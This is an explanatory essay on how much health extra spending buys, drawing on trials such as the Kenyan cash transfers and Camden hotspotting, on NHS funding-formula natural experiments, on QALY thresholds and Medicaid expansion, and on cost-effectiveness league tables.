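The Oregon lottery was far too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths. Suppose 0.5% of the entrants would normally die in a year. Even if insurance had prevented every death that year among those who gained it, the winners' death rate would have fallen by only 25%, because only a quarter of them gained insurance. With about 30,000 winners and 45,000 losers, a researcher would miss that difference about a quarter of the time. If insurance cut deaths by a more plausible 10%, detecting the effect through the lottery would take almost five million people in each group.

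The US tax authority, the IRS, accidentally made a trial of about that size possible. It planned to write to the 4.5 million households that had paid a tax penalty for lacking health insurance, telling them how to get covered. It didn't have enough money to reach them all, so it left out about 600,000 at random. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) compared these households with the 3.9 million that were sent a letter. The letters increased insurance coverage over the next two years and reduced deaths among middle-aged adults. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death for every 1,648 who were sent a letter.

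This is the best experimental evidence that health insurance saves lives in a rich country, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. Few people buy insurance because of a letter from the IRS. Even if one in twenty did, which is a generous assumption, the result would imply one fewer death within two years for every 82 people who gained coverage, or about 1.2% of them. That is close to the share of all Americans in this age group who die in two years. Perhaps the people who responded were much sicker than average. The true effect is also likely to be smaller than the estimate, because very few of the millions of people who took part changed their insurance, and the result can therefore be exaggerated in the same way as a small trial's.

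The results from RAND and the IRS letters are compatible. RAND gave more care to people who already had insurance, while the letters helped uninsured people get insurance. We would expect the first few thousand dollars of care to improve health more than the next few thousand. Economists have also studied deaths after states expanded Medicaid, a change that affected many more people than any lottery.

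### Safety inspections

California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. This is useful to researchers because inspectors often visit other workplaces after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces may already differ in safety from those not inspected. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), standard statistical adjustments for this can give highly inaccurate results.

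*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar eligible ones that the agency hadn't picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs at the inspected firms. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or firm survival.

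The 9% fall in injuries is a more reliable figure than the fall in costs. A few very expensive injuries can account for much of a firm's compensation costs, so costs vary more by chance than the number of injuries does. The larger fall in costs could mean that inspections prevent serious injuries in particular, or it could be partly due to chance.

The trial also comes close to measuring the marginal return, because it estimates the effect of one more inspection in a state that already has an inspectorate. It leaves out deterrence, because the managers of the 409 other workplaces knew that an inspector might come, and some presumably fixed their machines for that reason. If California abolished inspections, injuries could therefore rise by more than the trial suggests.

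### The programme that seemed to cut hospital visits by 40%

A small number of patients account for a large share of American health spending. In Camden, New Jersey, the Camden Coalition sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit such patients after they left hospital. The teams coordinated the patients' medical care and linked them with social services (*Health Care Hotspotting*, 2020). The idea attracted national attention, and other cities copied it.

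Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to either the programme or usual care. Patients in the programme visited the hospital about 40% less in the six months afterwards (Finkelstein 2020, *Hospital spending and 'regression to the mean'*), but the control group improved almost as much. Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the programme and 61.7% of those in usual care had returned to hospital. After adjustment, the programme group's rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with an interval from −6.0 to +7.6.

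The reason is regression to the mean. People chosen because of an unusually bad period tend to do better afterwards, even if nobody helps them. If 10,000 people each have a 10% chance of going to hospital in any six months, about 1,000 will go in the first six months. If a programme that does nothing enrols those 1,000, only about 100 will go in the next six months, and the programme will appear to have prevented 90% of hospital visits. Real patients differ in how sick they are, so the fall is smaller, but it can still be large. The same thing happens when a city installs speed cameras at the junctions that had the most crashes last year.

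Unlike Oregon's blood pressure result, Camden's confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a useful range of effects. The paper, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *A Clinical Trial Examines the Phenomenon of Healthcare "Hotspotting"*, says the data exclude a fall of more than six percentage points, or about a tenth of the control group's rate. Trials of other programmes for patients leaving hospital had reported reductions of 15 to 45%, but their patients were older and had simpler needs, so those successes may still be real.

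A follow-up paper listed by J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States* found that the programme improved the coordination of care. So the teams seem to have delivered their service, but it didn't improve the outcome. One plausible explanation is that social workers can help patients apply for housing but can't increase the supply of homes. The trial doesn't show that housing or income has no effect on these patients' health, because the programme changed neither very much.

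### Better neighbourhoods and cash in the United States

Moving to Opportunity did change where people lived. Between 1994 and 1998, the US housing department ran a lottery for about 4,600 poor families in public housing in five cities. One group received vouchers usable only in low-poverty areas, another received ordinary housing vouchers, and a third group received neither.

Ludwig and colleagues (2011), in *Neighborhoods, Obesity, and Diabetes*, tried to follow up 4,498 women from these families 10 to 15 years later. They obtained body mass index for 84% of the women and blood sugar results for 71%. In the control group, 20% had blood sugar high enough to indicate diabetes. In the group offered low-poverty vouchers, this rate was 4.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 0.8 to 7.8), and the rate of extreme obesity was 3.4 points lower (0.4 to 6.4). About half the families offered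 these vouchers used them, so the effect on those who moved was probably about twice as large.

These are real gains in health, though their size is uncertain. They also took many years to measure, and a two-year follow-up like Oregon's might have shown none. The vouchers didn't noticeably raise the women's incomes, so something about the areas themselves probably helped. The trial doesn't show whether that was safety, stress, food or exercise.

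US cash trials have found weaker effects on physical health. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 adults with low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Stress and food security improved at first, but the gains didn't last. People with the larger payments spent about $20 a month more on medical care. Surveys and blood tests showed no improvement in physical health, and the confidence intervals ruled out even quite small gains, as well as the gain one would predict from comparing the health of richer and poorer Americans. Much of the health gap between those groups must have causes other than the current effect of a few thousand extra dollars, such as education, childhood conditions or sick people earning less.

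In Chelsea, Massachusetts, a lottery that gave winners up to $400 a month during the pandemic reduced emergency visits. *Effect of Cash Benefits on Health Care Utilization and Health* (Agarwal, Cook and Liebman, 2024) studied 2,880 applicants and estimated 87 fewer visits per 1,000 people, with an interval from 14 to 160. It found no significant change in blood pressure, weight or blood sugar. Miller and colleagues found that cash increased emergency visits, so it is hard to generalise from the two trials about how cash affects them.

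Baby's First Years tests cash payments in infancy, when they might bring more benefit than in adulthood. It gives 1,000 low-income American mothers either $333 or $20 a month from soon after a birth. Results reported in 2025 showed no significant differences between the two groups of children at age four in language, self-control, behaviour or brain activity. None of these trials could have detected a change in deaths.

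### Cash and infant deaths in Kenya

The strongest evidence that cash saves lives comes from a part of western Kenya where about 4% of babies died before their first birthday. Even there, researchers needed a very large study because few children die. Edward Miguel, one of the economists who ran it, says in Michigan Public's *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies' lives* (2025) that a child's death is "still a relatively rare event", although infant and child mortality is about ten times the American rate.

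The charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, in three payments over eight months. The total was about 75% of such a household's annual spending. The 653 villages in the experiment were randomly assigned to receive the money or not. The share of villages receiving it in each surrounding area was also randomly set, at either one third or two thirds, so that researchers could measure effects on neighbours. For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) later collected records of 101,405 births, including 6,347 in eligible households during the payment years.

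Eligible households in control villages with little cash nearby had 40.2 infant deaths per 1,000 births. The paper's main estimate, which includes the benefit of money received by neighbours, is that cash reduced this by 19.5, or 48%. A simpler method gave a reduction of 17.9. Across all the treated villages, the average reduction in deaths before age five was 24.2 per 1,000 births. The standard error of 7.8 implies a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 40, so the cash could have prevented between about 15% and 69% of these deaths.

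Infant deaths fell by 39.7 per 1,000 when households were receiving cash in the month of a birth, but there was essentially no reduction when the payments ended before the pregnancy began. Recipients spent most of the money quickly, so little remained for a later birth.

The money seems to have worked in several ways:

- Mothers were 20 percentage points more likely to give birth in a hospital, compared with 44% in the control group.
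- Women worked about 24 fewer hours a week in the three months before and after a birth, while men's hours didn't change.
- Children went hungry less often, and mothers of infants had fewer serious health problems.

Deaths from complications of pregnancy and birth fell by 75%, which fits this explanation. *Study Finds Giving Pregnant Women Cash Transfers Cuts Infant Mortality in Half*, a summary from the University of Oxford, where one of the researchers is based, calls access to good health care "a crucial complement". The paper's own results are less clear, because infant deaths fell by about 20 per 1,000 even in places far from a hospital, where hospital births didn't significantly increase.

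A change in who had babies can't explain the largest fall in infant mortality. Births rose by about 10% for a while, and if healthier or richer women had most of the extra babies, infant mortality would have fallen without anyone becoming healthier. But the largest fall came in the first nine months after payments began, among babies whose mothers were already pregnant when their households learned about the money.

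There are better reasons for caution. If all the births had been independent, a trial with this many could reliably detect only a fall of about a third or more, so the estimate could easily be too high. Families also recalled births and deaths from years earlier, although the researchers found no difference between the groups before the payments. And Walker and colleagues replaced the equation they had planned to use for studying timing. Under that equation, cash appeared to increase deaths at every stage, which contradicted their overall result, so they judged it biased. They explain the change openly and have good statistical reasons for it, but the timing results deserve less confidence than the overall fall in deaths.

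A trial in Rwanda offers some support. Walker and colleagues describe 13 child deaths in its control group and two among families given cash, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also involved children who were already born when the money arrived, a group for which the Kenyan study found little effect.

Even if the cash saved many children, it was an expensive way to save them. Walker and colleagues estimate that it prevented 86 deaths, at about $127,000 each in ordinary dollars. Most of the households had no birth at the right time to benefit. If GiveDirectly had paid only households with a woman in the last three months of pregnancy, they estimate that each death prevented would have cost about $39,000. Using figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, they put the cost of malaria medicine at about $4,300 per life saved. Cash has other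 benefits, such as letting people buy food, roofs and livestock. GiveDirectly has since planned a pilot in Kenya for pregnant women.

### Why cash may save more lives in poor places

The Kenyan result fits the steep left side of the Preston curve. Walker and colleagues calculate that differences between countries alone would predict a 36% fall in infant mortality for an income increase as large as the transfers. This is reasonably close to their experimental estimate.

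Within the trial, nearly all the reduction in infant deaths came from the poorer half of the eligible households. Richer neighbours, who weren't eligible and had about twice the assets, saw no meaningful change in infant deaths, although local trade brought them some of the money. This comparison is more convincing than one between Kenya and the United States because all these families used the same hospitals and lived through the same droughts. But the researchers hadn't planned to split the households this way, and they had wealth data for only a small sample.

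The relative size of the payments can't explain all of the difference between the countries. The American payments of $1,000 a month were large, raising recipients' household incomes by around 40% for three years. A better explanation is that the Kenyan payments removed obstacles that few Americans face. Nearly all American women already give birth in hospital. A Kenyan woman who would have given birth at home and worked in the fields until the last week can lower the risk to her baby cheaply by going to hospital and stopping work earlier. An American adult with diabetes has no equally direct way to use an extra $1,000 to lower their own risk.

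The trials support this explanation only in part, because they measured different outcomes. In Kenya the outcome was infant deaths, while in the United States it was mostly blood tests, surveys and hospital visits among adults. American infant mortality is about 5.6 per 1,000 births, so a trial there would need about 18,000 births to detect a fall as large as Kenya's, and more than half a million to detect a fall of 10%. Baby's First Years has 1,000 mothers. It also began paying them after their babies were born, and the Kenyan results suggest that most of the chance to prevent a death had passed by then.

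## Natural experiments: what happens when budgets change for outside reasons

Health spending often varies for reasons unrelated to how sick people are, such as an old allocation rule, a state's politics or which ambulance company answers a call. Economists can use this variation in place of randomisation. It affects far more people than a trial can, so researchers can often measure effects on deaths. But because the money wasn't assigned at random, researchers have to argue that the people who got more of it would otherwise have been about as healthy as those who didn't.

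### How a budget formula becomes an experiment

The National Health Service (NHS) in England uses formulas to set local budgets. In simplified form:

budget per person = national average × age × extra needs × local prices × distance from target

The first three adjustments give more money to areas with older or sicker populations or higher costs. The last one exists because the government revises the formula every few years, which leaves some areas with much more or much less than their new target. The NHS moves these areas towards the target slowly to avoid sudden cuts. Two areas with the same needs can therefore have different budgets for years only because their past budgets differed.

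Anaya-Montes, Grašič and colleagues (2025), in *Do the Poor Gain More?*, used distance from target as an instrument for hospital spending in 2018. Among areas with similar age profiles, prices and deprivation, they found that an area whose index is 1% higher gets about 0.72% more money per person. Their results imply that it also has about 0.66% fewer deaths. If the index affects deaths only through the budget, the extra money caused that difference, so 1% more spending reduces deaths by about 0.92% (0.66 ÷ 0.72), with a 95% interval from 0.37% to 1.47%.

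The method makes an enormous difference to the answer. Martin, Claxton and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different types of NHS expenditure on health*, related total NHS spending in 2016/17 to years of life lost before age 75, using several parts of the formula as instruments:

| Method | Change in years of life lost with 1% more spending |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison of areas | +1.3% |
| Controls for need | −0.3% |
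| Instruments without controls | +1.8% |
| Instruments and controls | −1.6% to −1.8% |

In the raw comparison, spending appears to increase deaths because the funding formula gives more money to areas with sicker people. Controlling for deprivation and similar factors reverses the sign, and adding the instruments makes the estimated benefit about six times larger. Without the controls, the instruments give an even worse estimate than the raw comparison because they are still correlated with local need. The final estimate therefore depends as much on good controls as on the instruments.

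If that estimate is right, 1% more spending (£938 million) would prevent 7,750 to 8,840 deaths a year, at £106,000 to £121,000 each. This calculation applies the percentage to deaths at all ages, although the estimate comes from deaths before age 75.

### Are the instruments good enough?

The first well-known English estimates used census characteristics of local populations as instruments. Researchers chose these largely because they passed statistical tests, but social characteristics could plausibly affect deaths in ways other than through the health budget. The parts of the funding formula are better instruments because we know exactly how they change budgets.

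Even so, economists disagree about which parts to use. Martin and colleagues use the age and local price adjustments as well as distance from target. Anaya-Montes and colleagues argue that age and prices may be linked to deaths in ways other than through spending, and use them only as controls. When they added both as instruments, the effect of spending was no longer statistically significant. That could mean the two instruments are invalid, as Anaya-Montes and colleagues believe, but then the larger estimates from 2016/17 are less reliable too.

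Distance from target isn't random either, because it reflects past needs and politics. Anaya-Montes and colleagues find that it is somewhat correlated with local conditions. They argue that these old influences should have little direct effect on deaths today, after controlling for current age, prices and deprivation. This is plausible, but no test can establish it.

Some of the results are also too large to take literally. Martin and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about −5.5 for deaths from liver and other digestive disease, which implies that a 10% larger budget would prevent about 40% of them. Areas above target have often been so for years, so the estimate may include benefits that built up slowly. It may also include health differences that the controls missed. I am more confident that extra NHS money saves lives than that it saves this many.

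Vallejo-Torres (2024), in *Estimating the Incremental Cost Per QALY Produced by the Spanish NHS*, compared each of 17 regions with itself over 20 years, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between regions. She found that 1% more health spending raises quality-adjusted life expectancy by 0.06 to 0.075%, at a cost of €27,000 to €34,000 per QALY. This cost is several times the recent English estimates, which is another reason for caution. Extra spending may buy less health in Spain, but the methods also differ, and hers cannot fully remove the bias that arises when a region spends more because its health is getting worse.

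### From deaths to QALYs

Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, tried to include the gains in quality of life that death counts leave out. They divided NHS spending into 23 disease programmes, such as cancer and mental health. They first estimated how a change in an area's total budget was split between the programmes, then how each programme's budget affected deaths from its diseases. They could estimate the effect on deaths for only 11 of the 23 programmes.

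They converted the deaths into years of life, and the years into QALYs. These are their central results for spending in 2008/9:

| Benefits counted | Cost of one unit |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained | £25,214 per year |
| The same years, adjusted for quality of life | £30,270 per QALY |
| Better quality of life during illness as well | £12,936 per QALY |

The last step reduces the cost by more than half. Yet the team had no local data on quality of life, so they had to estimate it from the effects on deaths. Their method rests on three assumptions, which the University of York describes in its summary of the work:

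- The benefits of a year's spending all occur in that year, except that people whose deaths are prevented go on living.
- If a programme reduces the loss of life from a disease by 1%, it also reduces the loss of quality of life by 1%.
- The 12 programmes without usable death data achieve the same percentage improvement as the other 11.

The 12 programmes covered by the third assumption receive half of any change in spending but account for only 22% of the estimated health gain.

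Claxton and colleagues put the probability that the true cost is below £20,000 per QALY at 89%. But *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* points out that this probability reflects only the statistical error in their regressions, not the chance that one of the assumptions is wrong. That critique comes partly from the Office of Health Economics, which receives funding from the drug industry's trade association. The Office of Health Economics (2013) had earlier called the York work "complex and impressive" while objecting to its "strong assumptions". Drug companies benefit from a higher threshold, but the objections still deserve an answer.

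The central estimate depends partly on how long people live after the NHS prevents their death. It assumes about 4.5 years, as if they had become as healthy as other people of their age and sex. If they live only two more years, the cost rises to £29,314 per QALY, which Claxton and colleagues report as an upper bound. Their lower bound of £2,018 assumes that the benefits last for the rest of a patient's illness.

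The team also scaled up all the estimated changes in the programmes' budgets by 38%, because they added up to less than the change in the total budget. Without that adjustment, the cost would be £18,317.

The biggest uncertainty is about quality of life. In a later version of the York estimates, £10 million of extra spending buys 694 QALYs, and 500 of these come from better quality of life during illness. If the NHS is only half as good at relieving illness as it is at preventing deaths, the 500 falls to 250, the total falls to 444, and each QALY costs about £22,500. The critics think this is closer to the truth, partly because the NHS gives priority to preventing deaths.

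The York team replied with a structured survey of experts, who expected some of the benefits to arrive in later years and spending to reduce the burden of illness by a larger percentage than deaths. Both answers imply that the central estimate is too high. But the critics have a good reply to the first point, which is that comparing areas in a single year already attributes some benefits of earlier spending to that year's money. Adding the future benefits would therefore overstate the effect of spending.

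The critics' own evidence on quality of life is weaker. They cite an American study as showing that medical care could relieve only 10% of illness, but that figure is Kaplan and Milstein's estimate of the share of early deaths caused by deficient care. On the figures above, the cost would reach £30,000 per QALY only if the NHS were little more than a quarter as good at relieving illness as it is at preventing deaths. That seems unlikely for a service that spends so much on mental health, joints and eyes. I think a cost of £10,000 to £20,000 per QALY in 2008 is most likely, although £25,000 is possible.

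### What the money buys, and for whom

Later estimates from York have mostly been lower. The estimate from 2003 to 2012 data was about £10,000 per QALY. For 2016/17, Martin and colleagues estimated £5,400 to £5,800 when they treated the budget as a single sum, and £6,100 to £8,000 when they separated it into three types of spending.

Care that local NHS bodies bought, which includes most hospital treatment, cost £5,000 to £8,000 per QALY. Spending on family doctors seemed to prevent roughly four times as many deaths per pound, but estimates of its cost per QALY ranged from £3,000 to £12,000 depending on the controls used. For specialised services, such as dialysis and radiotherapy, the researchers found no significant effect on deaths. This is weak evidence against those services because they treat relatively few people, so even a large benefit to their patients could have little visible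 effect on an area's death rate.

Spending on prevention may buy even more health. Since 2013 English councils have received a separate public health grant, which pays for services such as sexual health clinics, drug treatment and help with quitting smoking. Martin, Lomas and Claxton (2019), in *Is an ounce of prevention worth a pound of cure?*, used the grant's funding formula to compare it with spending on treatment. In the *BMJ Open* version, the estimated cost of a QALY is about £3,800 through the grant and £13,500 through the NHS. Meanwhile, the government protected the NHS from direct cuts and planned to cut the grant by almost a fifth per person between 2015/16 and 2019/20.

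The comparison probably gets the order right, but its time frame is short. The study relates spending in one year to deaths over three years, while a person who quits smoking at 30 may avoid a death at 65. The researchers assume that areas' relative spending has been stable, so they can use the benefits of past spending to estimate the future benefits of new spending. That assumption is shaky here because the grant's formula was new.

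Anaya-Montes and colleagues studied NHS spending in 32,784 neighbourhoods with about 1,700 residents each. They found that 1% more spending reduced deaths by 0.88% in the least deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, 1.01% in the middle fifth and 0.76% in the most deprived fifth. Economists had generally found that extra money helps deprived areas most, as diminishing returns would suggest if poorer people receive less of the care they need. Anaya-Montes and colleagues suggest that better-off patients may be better at getting appointments, and that poorer patients often have several illnesses and fewer resources for recovery. The richest may gain less than the middle fifth because some would otherwise have paid for private care.

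The paper's claim that the middle group gains most is not secure. The text says the difference is significant in 10 of 12 versions of the analysis, but the results table marks it as significant in only four, and not in the preferred version. The choice of equation matters even more. Death rates are much higher in deprived neighbourhoods, so a slightly smaller percentage reduction there can mean more lives saved. The percentages above imply that £100 more per person would prevent about 80 deaths per 100,000 people in the most deprived fifth and 56 in the least deprived. A straight-line equation, which estimates the effect of £100 directly, gives 20 and 53. It is therefore unclear who benefits most, and unsafe to assume that a bigger hospital budget will narrow the health gap.

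Lin's newer analysis, *Does marginal healthcare funding reduce avoidable mortality and improve wellbeing?*, is an abstract for a conference in November 2026. It uses changes in budgets over time, calculating what each area would have received if its needs had stayed the same and only the national rules had changed. This avoids comparing areas that were always different. An extra £1,000 per person reduced preventable deaths by 101.2 per 100,000 people, but had no significant effect on deaths that timely treatment can avert.

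That would be an increase of nearly 80% on average funding of £1,270 per person. It works out at almost £1 million per preventable death avoided, roughly nine times the cost that Martin and colleagues found for deaths in general. The gap may be partly because Lin measures only short-run effects on some causes of death. Oddly, Lin also finds that health care funding reduces deaths avoidable through prevention but not those avoidable through treatment, and suggests that prevention is more productive at the margin. The abstract also reports that raising one person's life satisfaction by one point for a year costs £1,282, compared with a government benchmark of £13,000. The abstract gives too little detail to judge these results, but they suggest that the effect on deaths could be much smaller than the York estimates.

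### What a new drug takes from other patients

Suppose NICE approves a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY, and the NHS spends £10 million a year on it. Patients who take the drug gain 333 QALYs. If the budget is fixed, the NHS has to take the £10 million from other care. At £12,936 per QALY, that care would have produced 773 QALYs, so the population loses about 440 QALYs overall. Economists call the 773 QALYs the health opportunity cost of the drug.

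The other estimates give smaller losses:

| Cost per QALY of the care given up | QALYs given up | Net effect of a drug at £30,000 per QALY | Net effect of a drug at £35,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12,936 | 773 | −440 | −487 |
| £22,500 | 444 | −111 | −159 |
| £29,314 | 341 | −8 | −55 |

Claxton and colleagues apply this to ranibizumab, a drug for a diabetic eye disease. At its original price, it would have cost the NHS up to £80 million a year, displacing 6,184 QALYs and causing 411 deaths among other patients. About four fifths of the lost QALYs would have come from worse quality of life during illness, mostly among people with respiratory, neurological, circulatory and mental illnesses. Unlike the people who needed the eye drug, who could speak for themselves, these patients could not have been identified.

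NICE's threshold rose to £25,000–35,000 per QALY in April 2026, after a trade deal in which Britain agreed to pay more for new medicines in return for the United States sparing British drug exports from tariffs. Supporters say that inflation had eroded the old range, unchanged for two decades, and that low prices discourage companies from launching drugs in Britain. Opponents reply that even the old range was too high, because the NHS could already buy a QALY for much less by spending on other care.

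The inflation argument is somewhat persuasive because the costs in the table are in 2008 or 2012 prices. If they had risen with other prices, the bottom row would no longer show a loss at £35,000. But the health service can also become more productive, so a QALY doesn't have to get more expensive when prices rise. Between 2007 and 2008, the NHS budget grew by 2% in real terms while the estimated cost of a QALY fell by 8%. The estimates for 2016/17 are lower still, even before adjusting for inflation.

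The government's figures are hard to reconcile. As Martin and colleagues note, the health department has used £15,000 per QALY in its impact assessments. At that rate, paying for a drug at the new upper limit displaces more than twice as much health as the drug provides. The Treasury's figure of £70,000 may justify a larger health budget, but it doesn't justify spending that budget on expensive drugs. If ministers pay for the drugs with new money, no existing patient has to lose care, though the same money would still buy more health elsewhere in the NHS. The better defence of high prices is that they reward companies for developing drugs that will help future patients. To assess that defence, we would need to know how much extra research the higher British prices lead to.

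The estimates also suggest that a large cut does more harm than an equally large increase does good. Claxton and colleagues found that changes in spending had bigger effects on health in areas below their target budget than in areas above it, as we would expect with diminishing returns. A drug that costs the NHS a great deal in total should therefore face a lower threshold than one that costs it little, because it forces local managers to cut more than their least valuable services.

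### Insurance and hospital care in the United States

The best large natural experiment in the United States is the expansion of Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act. From 2014 the Act let states extend Medicaid to more adults with low incomes, but some states refused for political reasons. *Medicaid and Mortality* (Miller, Johnson and Wherry, 2021) compares adults in the two groups of states who were approaching retirement age and likely to qualify under the expanded rules. Their death rates had followed similar trends before 2014. Afterwards, annual mortality among these adults fell by 0.132 percentage points in the states that expanded Medicaid, relative to the others, which was 9.4% of the average rate.

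Wyse and Meyer (2025), in *Saved by Medicaid*, followed 37 million low-income adults, several hundred times as many as in the Oregon lottery. They committed to an analysis plan in advance, which economists rarely do with this kind of data. The Medicaid expansions raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and reduced deaths in the whole group by 2.5%. If only the new enrollees benefited, their risk of death fell by 2.5 ÷ 12, or about 21%. Younger adults accounted for nearly half of the years of life saved.

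States that expanded Medicaid could have differed from the others in ways that began to matter only after 2014, such as their response to opioids or covid. But the two studies used different data and both found that coverage reduces deaths, as did the trial of letters from the US tax authority. Together, these results make it very likely that Medicaid saves some lives.

Wyse and Meyer estimate that Medicaid costs the government $5.4 million per life saved, or $179,000 per year of life. The cost per year of life is several times the English figure of £25,214, partly because Americans pay more for the same care. Medicaid also protects poor families from medical bills, a benefit not included in these figures.

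In the United States, the ambulance company that responds to a call often influences which hospital the patient goes to. *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care* (Doyle, Graves and colleagues, 2015) compared older patients who lived near each other but went to different hospitals because different ambulance companies picked them up. Going to a hospital with costs one standard deviation higher reduced deaths within a year by about 10%. The expensive hospitals carried out more procedures, which seems to explain much of the benefit. The gains from additional spending shrank as spending rose.

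*Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2010) compares American babies born just below and just above 1,500 grams. Doctors classify babies below that weight as having very low birth weight and give them more care. A baby of 1,490 grams is otherwise almost the same as one of 1,510 grams, and if anything slightly more at risk. Yet the death rate was about one percentage point lower just below the cutoff than just above it, where it was 5.5%. Hospital care for the babies just below the cutoff cost about $4,000 more. The researchers estimate that each life saved cost around $550,000, far less than the value of a statistical life that American regulators use.

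Barreca and colleagues (2011), in *Saving Babies?*, found a weakness in that result. Hospitals often round birth weights, so an unusual number of babies are recorded at exactly 1,500 grams, and these babies die more often than those recorded just above or below that weight. The estimated benefit becomes much smaller when babies recorded at or very near 1,500 grams are excluded. The extra care may still help, but saving a life this way probably costs more than $550,000.

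Patients in both studies were in serious danger, and extra care could help them quickly. Most adults in the RAND experiment were not in serious danger, which may be why free care did so little for them. A national budget pays for the care of both kinds of patient, so its marginal return depends on whose care expands when the budget grows.

### Cuts

When a government cuts health spending because of a deficit, researchers can measure the effects of the lost funding. After 2007, Italy required regions with large health deficits to reduce their costs. According to *Death by austerity?*, the policy reduced spending and increased avoidable deaths by 3%. Hospitals lost capacity, and more patients travelled from the south to the north for treatment.

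The cuts in foreign aid since 2025 are much larger relative to the services they affect. The United States cancelled most of its Agency for International Development (USAID) programmes, and Britain, France and Germany also cut their aid. Clinics in some countries lost staff or medicines within weeks.

The most widely quoted estimate of deaths from the USAID cuts comes from a model by Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet*. They first related death rates in 133 countries to the USAID money each received between 2001 and 2021. They found that countries with high funding had 15% lower mortality than they would otherwise have had, and 32% lower mortality among young children. They then projected that the cuts would cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including more than 4.5 million among children under five.

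The projection has the same weakness as other comparisons between countries, because places that received more aid may have improved partly for other reasons. It also depends on how much of the lost money governments and other donors replace. If a country loses nearly all its aid, the average return is a better guide than the marginal return, because the country loses its most valuable programmes along with its least valuable.

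Early measurements mostly cover services rather than deaths. *AIDS, Crisis and the Power to Transform* (UNAIDS, 2025) reports that the number of Nigerians starting preventive HIV drugs fell from 40,000 to 6,000 a month. This is strong evidence that the money had been paying for something people used. It doesn't show how many will die, because only some of the people who went without the drugs would have caught HIV, and an untreated infection usually takes years to kill.

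The uneven cuts to American aid create a natural experiment. Some countries and districts depended on this money far more than others, for reasons largely unrelated to how their death rates would have changed after 2025 without the cuts. Researchers could compare them the way economists compared American states, but they need reliable counts of deaths, and many of the poorest countries don't register every death. For decades these countries relied on the Demographic and Health Surveys, which ask women about the births and deaths of their children. USAID, the surveys' main funder, ended its support in 2025.

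## Cost-effectiveness comparisons: how much depends on what is bought

An estimate for a whole health budget, such as £12,936 per QALY for the NHS, averages over the thousands of different things the budget pays for and hides the differences between them. Economists study those differences by calculating the cost per life saved, or per year of life saved, for many separate measures and ranking the results. OMB, the White House budget office, calls such a ranking a league table. It published its first one in 1992, covering 50 rules that reduce risk.

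### Five hundred measures on one scale

The best-known ranking comes from Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*. They collected published economic analyses of American measures that reduce the risk of early death, from vaccinations to aircraft safety to limits on benzene. They accepted analyses that were in English, concerned measures relevant to the United States and gave figures for both costs and benefits. Where necessary, they revised the published estimates so that all used the same definitions. For each measure they then calculated:

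cost per life-year = (cost of the measure − savings it produces) ÷ years of life saved

They discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. These are the medians that Tengs and colleagues found for 587 measures:

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing fatal injuries | $48,000 |
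| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year saved. Costs also varied widely among measures of the same type. Among medical measures, screening women aged 50 to 65 for breast cancer every three years cost about $2,700 per life-year saved, compared with $158,000 for heart transplants.

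### Buying in order

A league table shows where diminishing returns can come from. Suppose a country can choose among five measures that each cost $100 million a year:

| Measure | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations | 500 | $200,000 |
| Smoke alarms | 200 | $500,000 |
| Crash barriers | 100 | $1 million |
| Office sprinklers | 40 | $2.5 million |
| Factory filters | 10 | $10 million |

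The total number of lives saved depends on the order in which the country buys them. Each block below stands for about 50 lives:

| Total spent | Cheapest lives first | Most expensive lives first |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | ■■■■■■■■■■ 500 | 10 |
| $200 million | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ 700 | ■ 50 |
| $300 million | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ 800 | ■■■ 150 |
| $400 million | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ 840 | ■■■■■■■ 350 |
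| $500 million | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ 850 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ 850 |

Returns on the same five measures diminish if they are bought in the best order and increase if they are bought in the worst, even though no single measure becomes less effective.

If the country now spends $200 million on filters and sprinklers, it saves 50 lives. Adding crash barriers would increase its budget by half and save another 100 lives. Switching the original $200 million to vaccinations and smoke alarms instead would save 650 more lives than filters and sprinklers do, at no extra cost. If the country kept funding programs in its current order, it would need $470 million to save as many lives as the switch would.

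New money can do nearly as well if it is spent on the right program. An extra $100 million for vaccinations would save 500 lives without anyone having to give up their filters. So a badly run budget can have a higher marginal return than a well-run one, because the cheapest ways to save lives are still unfunded.

### Twice as many years of life for the same money

Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, applied this reordering to real measures in a 1996 study. Tengs summarised the results in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the think tank NCPA. National figures existed for 185 of the 587 measures. Experts estimated what share of the people who could benefit from each measure already did.

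The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1,230,000 years of life. Measured in lives, the gain would have been about 60,200 a year.

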